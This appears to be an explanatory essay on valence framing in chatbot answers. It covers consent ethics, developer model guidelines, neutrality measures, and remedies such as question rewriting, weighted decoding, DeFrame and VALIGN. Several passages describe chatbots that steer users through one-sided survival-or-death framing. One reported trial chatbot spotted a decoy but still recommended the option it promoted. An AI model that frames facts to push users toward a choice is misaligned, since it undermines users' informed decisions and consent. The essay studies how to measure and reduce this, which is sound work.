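In medicine, framing raises the question of whether a patient has really agreed. In the invented figures, if nobody reacts to the frames in the unexpected direction, 55 of every 100 patients would accept after either sentence, 30 would refuse after either, and 15 would accept only if they read about survivors. So when a doctor describes the outcome in terms of survivors, 70 patients accept, and about one in five of them would have refused after the other sentence.

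In *Consent and the Problem of Framing Effects* (2011), the philosopher Jason Hanna considers people like these 15, who consent to an operation under one description but would refuse it under another that is equally informative. Their consent suggests that they have waived their right not to be operated on, but their disposition to refuse suggests that they haven't, and there is no more reason to go by one description than the other. Hanna concludes that such a patient's consent is irrelevant to whether operating is permissible.

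This conclusion is drastic, and it is hard to apply because nobody can tell which 15 patients it covers. Almost any decision might have gone differently with some other wording, so if that were enough to undermine consent, very little consent would be valid.

Eric Chwang takes a middle position in *Consent's Been Framed* (2016). He argues that framing effects can invalidate a patient's consent, just as ignorance of an operation's risks can, but that doctors can restore valid consent by removing the framing effect, just as they can by informing an ignorant patient. A surgeon could give the patient the other figure and ask again. This wouldn't harm the 55 who would accept either way, and it would give the other 15 a chance to notice that their answer depends on the wording.

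Chwang's view is more useful because it gives the doctor something to do, and it also fits with Sher and McKenzie's argument. A patient who draws a sound inference from a doctor's choice of words is responding to information, so the framing effect is no reason to doubt the patient's consent. But if a chatbot always reports survivors rather than deaths, a patient who draws the same inference from its wording has been misled, even though every word was true, and is closer to Chwang's ignorant patient.

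A patient may decide whether to have an operation based on a chatbot's answer, before a surgeon asks for consent. For decisions about loans or courses, there is often no later conversation in which someone supplies the other figure, such as the failure rate when the chatbot gave only the pass rate.

### What developers ask of their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. Framing is usually such a situation, because hardly any user says which half of a statistic to report.

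The closest the Spec comes to demanding neutrality is asking the model to approach questions objectively by default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. In discussing this rule, Constantin (2026) mentions the growing criticism of chatbots that flatter their users (*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

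It isn't clear how the rule applies to chatbot B. A patient who writes "90 of 100 people survive this" may be hoping for encouragement, and a model that answers in the same terms could be telling them what they want to hear. But OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance and now wants style to adapt to what people prefer. Copying the user's frame is good service if framing is a matter of style, but a fault if it is a matter of objectivity. The evidence that frames can change decisions favours treating framing as a matter of objectivity, at least when the stakes are high.

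The Spec also addresses the reflective standard, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI asks the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. The model may raise these, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". It therefore shouldn't pick the survival frame on the grounds that 68% of patients would accept on reflection. It may help a patient reflect, for example by adding the other figure, but it may not use the wording to steer the patient toward the predicted choice.

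Other rules concern steering. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) committed not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or undermining human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that the new version leaves these "red line" principles unchanged. OpenAI's earlier announcement *Sharing the latest Model Spec* said that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* says that the version announced then also prohibits steering by selective emphasis.

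A rule against agendas covers a model that mentions deaths to discourage a patient from treatment. It doesn't clearly cover chatbot A, whose wording is a habit with no aim behind it, even though the habit could change as many decisions as an agenda would. A rule against selective emphasis comes closer to covering both, but someone has to decide whether reporting 90 survivors "emphasises" them when the reader can work out the number of deaths.

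Anthropic's equivalent document is the constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action. The constitution tells Claude not to create false impressions through misleading framing, selective emphasis or technically true statements. Claude may still choose what to emphasise and frame things with compassion, as long as it doesn't deceive. For example, if someone asks whether they could have prevented their pet's death, Claude needn't dwell on what they missed, but it shouldn't falsely say that nothing could have been done.

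By this standard, "90 of 100 patients were alive" is acceptable if the reader ends up with a true belief about the risk. It is a problem if the reader wrongly infers that the operation is unusually safe. The constitution therefore seems to permit a one-sided frame in many cases, as long as it misleads nobody.

The constitution also suggests testing for manipulation by asking whether Claude would be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. A chatbot that disclosed its framing would have to say something like "I have counted the survivors, and the other 10 patients died". This adds the number of deaths, so the answer no longer has a single frame.

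These documents state aims that models may not meet. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have answers too obvious to show the model what to do in difficult cases. Choosing between two true and equivalent sentences is one such case.

### Political neutrality as an approximation

Developers face a similar problem with politics. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no model can fully achieve it. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it.

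Several of their arguments carry over to valence framing. They say there is no neutral point on the political spectrum, because moderate views are also a position. Similarly, the 62.5% midpoint in the invented example isn't neutral just because it is in the middle. They also say that doing nothing favours the stronger side. In the same way, a chatbot that refuses to give a survival figure leaves the patient with whatever frame the hospital's leaflet used. They point out that a model could be neutral on average but biased in particular answers, as the coin-tossing chatbot is.

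Another of Fisher and colleagues' arguments doesn't carry over to survival figures. One of their eight techniques, "reasonable pluralism", is to present every reasonable viewpoint. They admit that people will disagree about which viewpoints are reasonable, that nobody can include them all, and that giving weak views equal space can mislead. Survival figures are much easier to present in full because every patient is either alive or dead, so the percentages who survived and died cover everyone. Both figures are true, so a chatbot can state them without treating a weak argument as equal to a strong one.

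Neutrality is also easier to evaluate in framing. Fisher and colleagues note that the consequences of an action are uncertain and that nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intentions. An experiment can measure the consequences of framing by giving two groups differently worded sentences. Researchers can't observe a model's intentions, but they can check whether its frames favor the options it recommends, as we would expect if it were using them to persuade.

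Two of the other techniques make opposite demands. "Uniform neutrality" requires a model to give about the same answer whatever it knows about the user, while "reflective neutrality" gives each user a model that shares their leaning. Chatbot B uses the user's wording to decide what to say, so it meets the reflective standard but not the uniform one. Fisher and colleagues say that, of fairness and user agency, uniform neutrality provides only fairness and reflective neutrality only user agency.

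OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test that gives models about 500 prompts on 100 topics, written with different political slants, and scores the answers for five kinds of bias. The models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. The bias usually appeared as personal opinions, one-sided coverage or charged language that escalated the user's own. The test measures even-handedness between viewpoints, so a model could pass it while always reporting a policy's results as the number of people who lost their jobs rather than the number who kept them.

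### Which meanings an evaluation can test

An evaluation can test two of the four meanings on a large scale, and a third for a few questions at great expense. The table shows what each test would involve.

| Meaning | What to test | What counts as passing | What a chatbot that passes could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No valence | Nothing, for a statement of a single outcome | No such statement can pass | Not applicable |
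| Both figures | Whether each answer gives both figures, and in which order | Both figures every time, with each order about equally common | Word the two figures unequally, as in "but 10 were dead" |
| Reflective choice | Whether users choose as people do after long reflection | Close agreement, if reflection leads to the same choice from either frame | Steer users without their knowledge |
| Even-handedness | Frame rates when the advice changes and the survival figure doesn't | A difference smaller than a margin fixed in advance | Count survivors in every answer |

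Researchers who say they are testing wording that is neither positive nor negative are probably testing tone. An answer without words such as "sadly" still has a frame.

To test even-handedness, researchers can use the prompts about severe and mild pain described earlier. If the frame rate is near 50% and the true rates in the two halves are equal, they need about 2,100 independent answers in each half for an 80% chance of showing that the rates differ by less than 5 percentage points. Collecting that many answers costs much less with a chatbot than with people.

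An even-handed chatbot can still have a constant tilt, so its overall frame rate should appear next to the result of an even-handedness test. For example, a company could truthfully report that its model's frame rate changes by less than 5 points with the advice the model gives, and that the model counts survivors in 95% of answers. Readers would know from the second figure that an experiment on users is still necessary. If the company reported only that the model's framing was "neutral", they wouldn't know which of the four meanings of the word it had tested.

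## Reducing framing effects in answers

### Giving readers both figures

The easiest way to reduce framing effects is to give both frames, as in "90 of 100 patients were alive at one year and 10 were dead", which adds only a few words. The effect of giving only one frame can be large. *The Effect of How Outcomes Are Framed on Decisions* cites an earlier review by Moxey and colleagues, in which people were 1.51 times as likely to prefer surgery after reading survival figures as after reading death figures. If 40% chose surgery after reading about deaths, about 60% would choose it after reading about survivors.

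Two experiments suggest that people who read both the positive and the negative framing choose much as people do after reading the positive framing alone. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who read only death rates were less inclined to choose surgery than people who read survival rates, either alone or alongside death rates. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, describes a randomised experiment on a choice between a toxic but more effective treatment and a milder, less effective one. People found the toxic treatment less desirable after the negative frame than after either the positive frame or a mixture of the two.

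If chatbot users respond in the same way, adding the number of survivors to an answer that counts only deaths will change more decisions than adding the number of deaths to an answer that counts only survivors. One possible reason is that people who read only about deaths think about the threat and not the opportunity, and a survival figure makes them consider the opportunity too, with or without the number of deaths. But these results don't show that giving both figures has exactly the same effect as giving survival figures alone, and a difference of a few points would be easy to miss.

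Wording can still affect decisions when an answer gives both figures. In DeKay's fully described problems, a 10-point effect remained. An answer that gives both figures should therefore name each outcome directly ("alive" and "dead") instead of negating one of them.

The International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration, which sets criteria for leaflets and websites that help patients choose treatments, recommends showing survival and death rates together. It also recommends using the same denominator and time span for every option.

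Changing the format of a single figure seems to help less. Counts such as "2 of 5" did no better than percentages in the earlier experiment on drugs and replication rates. Pictographs, which draw each patient as a small symbol, don't always solve the problem either, because they can also show only one side of the outcome. In a 2010 experiment described in the cancer review, people chose between hormone therapy alone and hormone therapy with chemotherapy. Those who saw a pictograph of survivors only were less likely to prefer the combined treatment than those who saw survivors, deaths and causes of death. The causes of death were extra information, so this isn't a pure framing effect.

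### Rewriting the user's question

A chatbot can give both figures and still change its advice with the user's wording, as chatbot C does. Zhang and colleagues tested a remedy for this, which they call probability canonicalization. It converts the user's probability into a standard form before the model sees it:

1. Find the sentence that gives the probability, such as "There is a 40% chance that it will not lead to a positive outcome."
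2. Subtract the figure from 100% to get the probability of the other outcome.
3. Replace the sentence with one that gives both, always starting with the good outcome: a 60% probability that it will lead to a positive outcome and a 40% probability that it will not.
4. Send the rewritten question to the model.

They compared this with instructing the model, before the question, to work out both probabilities, base its advice on them and the facts, and ignore whether the wording was positive or negative. They collected 1,152 pairs of answers for each version, using the same 32 situations and three models as in their noise-floor test.

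| Version of the question | Advice changed category | Advice reversed | Rise in risk score after negative wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational, no remedy | 34.2% | 0.52% | 0.36 |
| With the instruction | 22.8% | 1.56% | 0.15 |
| With both probabilities | 6.7% | 0.35% | −0.01 |

The noise floor was 7.1%, so the instruction removed about two-fifths of the disagreement caused by the wording, and the rewriting removed all of it. Reversals between yes and no rose from 6 pairs to 18 with the instruction, but Zhang and colleagues don't treat this as a reliable increase.

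After step 3 of the rewriting, the positive and negative questions are identical, so the test compares the model's answers to the same text. Disagreement was therefore bound to fall to about the noise floor, whichever standard sentence the researchers chose.

The test also doesn't show which way the advice moved. Suppose a model recommends an operation to 60% of patients who write about survivors and 40% of those who write about deaths. After the rewriting, it would get the same consistency score whether it recommended the operation to 60% of both groups, 40% of both or any other equal share. The standard sentence puts the good outcome first and describes the bad one by negation, and both choices might make the advice more favourable to the operation. A researcher can check this by comparing the advice after the standard sentence with the advice after each original wording, and by reversing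 the order of the two probabilities.

Rewriting is also harder outside a benchmark. Each test question had a slot for the probability sentence, but a real user might write "my surgeon says most people do fine", which contains no figure to convert. A program also has to describe the opposite outcome correctly, since not making money can mean breaking even rather than losing money. If a language model does the rewriting, it may add or drop facts. If the surgeon's wording was a clue to how well the operation usually goes, the standard sentence removes that clue.

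This remedy gives the model both figures, but the model could still report only that 90 of 100 patients were alive. Developers could run a similar procedure on the answer, adding the missing figure to every statistic before the user sees it.

### Prompts and word choice

Alessa and colleagues tested 18 methods of reducing bias in models' output. Three targeted false statements about the news, and the other 15 targeted summaries. Some of the 15 were instructions, such as telling the model to be an unbiased summariser and preserve the sentiment of the text. Others split the text into parts, reordered it or changed how the model picks words.

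Alessa and colleagues tested each of the 15 methods on three models and two kinds of text, for a total of 90 combinations. In their full results, the share of summaries whose sentiment label differed from the source's fell in only 27 of them. All 15 methods lowered this share in Phi-3-mini's summaries of product reviews, where it was by far the highest to begin with. In the other five pairings of model and text, it fell in 12 of 75 combinations. The instruction to be unbiased lowered the share from 21.9% to 21.0% in Llama-3-8B's news summaries, but raised it from 14.9% to 24.0% in Llama-3.2-3B's review summaries.

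Weighted token decoding did best on Llama-3-8B's review summaries. To write each word, or piece of a word, a language model gives every option a probability and then picks one. Weighted decoding multiplies the probability of negative words by 0.3 and the probability of keywords from the middle of the source by 2. The table shows the share of changed labels before and after applying this method.

| Model | Product reviews | News interviews |
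|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% to 18.9% | 22.1% to 29.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% to 13.6% | 21.9% to 24.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% to 25.0% | 26.2% to 28.9% |

The fall from 14.5% to 13.6% is a net improvement of 9 summaries in 1,000, which could easily be due to chance. In four of the six settings, the method made things worse.

Suppressing negative words also seemed to worsen Llama-3-8B's bias towards the start of the text when it summarised reviews. The share of summaries that resembled the text's first third clearly more than its middle third rose from 7.0% to 18.4%. But all 15 methods raised this share for the same model and reviews, to between 11.5% and 22.9%, so the cause may be something the treated summaries had in common rather than the suppression of negative words.

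A more basic objection is that suppressing negative words pushes every summary in the same direction. Without the method, 8.0% of Llama-3-8B's review summaries were more negative than the review and 6.5% were more positive. Making negative words rarer might correct the first group but would tend to make the second worse. For news interviews, more summaries had already shifted positive (11.6%) than negative (10.3%), and the method increased the total number of shifts.

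The score doesn't show this problem because it counts positive and negative shifts as equally bad. A method that prevented ten negative shifts but caused nine positive ones would appear to help slightly, although its main effect would be to make the summaries more positive. Reporting the two directions separately would reveal this.

In answers about the operation, the method would make words such as "dead" and "mortality" rarer, so the model would more often report the 90 survivors. Its frame rate would rise towards 100%, whatever it had been before. This would introduce a new bias, unless the model had been reporting deaths too often and the developer had a reason to prefer survival wording. Even then, a patient who asks how many people died needs an answer that mentions deaths.

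### Having the model consider the opposite frame

*DEFRAME* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) describes a way to make a model check its first answer. The model answers the question, rewrites the question in the opposite frame, writes a short guideline for answering both versions fairly, and then revises its answer. This takes four calls to the model per question, so it is slower and more expensive than answering once.

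Lim and colleagues tested DeFrame on social stereotypes. One example compares "men are more rational than women" with "women are more emotional than men". They measured framing disparity, which is a model's bias score on positively worded questions minus its score on negatively worded ones. On BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, DeFrame reduced the size of this gap by 92% on average across eight models and reduced bias by 93%.

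The step that considers the opposite frame may not account for most of that. Lim and colleagues added the steps one at a time, and the table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on three groups of BBQ questions. A value of 0 means the wording made no difference to the bias.

| Steps used | Disability | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | −12.3 | −3.9 | −6.0 |
| Revision | 2.1 | −5.1 | −1.0 |
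| Guideline and revision | 3.4 | −2.8 | 0.8 |
| Opposite frame, guideline and revision | 0.2 | −2.5 | −0.8 |

For disability and race, asking the model to revise its answer removed most of the gap. Adding the opposite frame made a clear further difference only for disability. A developer who can't make four calls might get much of the benefit from two, although revision alone widened the gap for gender.

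It is also uncertain how well the method would work for advice. The BBQ questions in this test leave out the information needed to choose between two people, so the right answer is always "unknown", and a model can score perfectly by becoming more cautious. If it answered "uncertain" to every patient who asked about the operation, its advice would be perfectly consistent but of little use. Lim and colleagues also saw improvements on yes-or-no decisions about people of different genders and races, but that test measured discrimination, not whether the decisions were good.

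### Changing the model's internal state

Hwang and colleagues developed a method called VALIGN alongside their Fragile benchmark. Like DeFrame, it doesn't retrain the model. As the model reads a prompt, VALIGN changes h, the long list of numbers that represents what the model has read so far.

First, an instruction tells the model to step back from the urgency, vividness and emotional pull of a situation and let its core values guide it. The method then adds a direction, w, which the researchers obtained by asking the model what values it uses to make decisions. Finally, it removes four directions, v₁ to v₄, along which the numbers change most when the researchers alter a scenario's time horizon or vividness. With α setting the strength of the second step, the calculation is

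h* = h + αw

h′ = h* − Σ (h* · vᵢ)vᵢ.

The sum is the part of h* that lies along the four directions, so subtracting it leaves the model with less information about urgency and vividness.

VALIGN reduced the share of decisions that changed with the framing from 28.6% to 13.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 21.9% to 18.2% for Mistral-7B and from 32.3% to 21.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. The opening instruction, used alone, achieved about half of the reduction for Llama, a quarter for Mistral and nearly all of it for Qwen.

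That seems to conflict with another of Hwang and colleagues' findings, that telling models to be objective made them far less consistent. With that instruction, all three models changed between 50% and 54% of their decisions. But each scenario had two options, so a model that answered at random would change its decision half the time. Rates this close to chance suggest that the instruction disrupted the models' answers in general, rather than making them more sensitive to framing. Together with Zhang's results, this shows that an instruction's effect depends heavily on its wording and the model, so developers have to test the exact text.

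VALIGN's effect on accuracy varied by task and model. On questions about which patient to treat first, accuracy rose for all three models, by up to 8.2 percentage points. On conflicts between social roles, such as being a parent and an employee, it rose by up to 16.5 points for Qwen but fell by up to 14.3 for Llama and 18.8 for Mistral. Hwang and colleagues suggest that a model's own values may sometimes conflict with what the task requires.

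The method may also make a model less responsive to changes that should matter. The 13.2% of decisions that changed after reframing is lower than the roughly 20% that changed when the untreated Llama model was given plain paraphrases. This could mean that the model is more stable, or that it responds less to the scenario itself. Urgency, for example, is sometimes a fact rather than a frame, as when a patient will die without an operation this week.

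Fragile uses emphasis framing, so we don't know whether VALIGN would help with survival and death figures. A researcher could look for the relevant directions using pairs such as "90 were alive" and "10 were dead". Even then, applying the method would require access to a model's internal calculations, which most companies that build chatbots on someone else's model don't have.

### Using a chatbot to check one's own reasoning

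Another approach is to help users notice when the presentation of a choice is influencing them. In its August 2025 trial, BIT tested whether a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash could do this. The scenarios covered biases similar to valence framing, but not valence framing itself.

In one scenario, participants had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then learned that a better room was available for free. Without a chatbot, those who had already paid a non-refundable $300 were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel than those who had paid only a $30 deposit. When participants had to consult the chatbot first, the gap fell to 16 points. In another scenario, a taxi driver took the more reliable of two routes to the airport. Without the chatbot, participants were 32 points more likely to switch to the less reliable route if the driver had been unlucky and arrived late.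 With the chatbot's help, they were 10 points more likely to switch.

The chatbot made a third bias, the decoy effect, worse. Participants chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that included both online and print. Some also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription at the same high price. Adding the decoy lowered the share choosing the cheap option by about 10 percentage points without the chatbot and 30 with it. In BIT's own tests, the chatbot could identify the decoy and explain how it worked, but still recommend the option the decoy was meant to promote.

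BIT also tried a chatbot that asked questions to make people reflect instead of giving answers. It didn't significantly reduce the effect of money already spent. This suggests that the first chatbot helped mainly by telling people which option was better, not by improving how they thought. When participants later faced similar choices about gym classes and a cinema ticket without any chatbot, those who had used one earlier did no better than those who hadn't. Higher drop-out in the chatbot groups could account for some of these differences.

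The trial gives some reason to think that a chatbot could reduce framing effects when a patient brings it a one-sided leaflet, because it can supply the missing figure. It is a less promising safeguard when it wrote the one-sided sentence itself. A user can check a particular statistic by asking how many patients died, without a general discussion of bias.

### Checking that a remedy works

A developer should test a remedy on questions that weren't used to design it. Zhang and colleagues developed theirs on eight situations and tested it on 32 others. The test should also include pairs of questions whose facts differ. If a model now gives the same advice whether it is told that 90 of 100 people survive or that 10 of 100 die, its advice should still change when only 60 survive.

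Most FrameBench-HPS situations have no agreed right answer, so the developer also needs some questions that have one, such as the earlier choice between two index funds. Running these questions before and after the remedy would show whether it causes losses like those VALIGN caused on role conflicts. The developer should also record the number of calls to the model and the length of the answers, since users may skip a second figure if it comes at the end of a long explanation.

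The last test checks whether the order of the two figures affects users' decisions, since answers that always give both no longer have a positive and a negative version to compare. Half of the participants would read "90 were alive and 10 were dead" and half would read the figures in reverse order. If about half of the participants choose the operation and the order makes no difference, showing that any effect is smaller than 3 percentage points would take about 5,800 people per group.

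The experiment should also include people who read the chatbot's original answers, because a change that makes the advice more consistent can still shift decisions in one direction. If 60% of users chose the operation before the change and 65% chose it afterwards, a higher consistency score would not by itself justify the extra operations.
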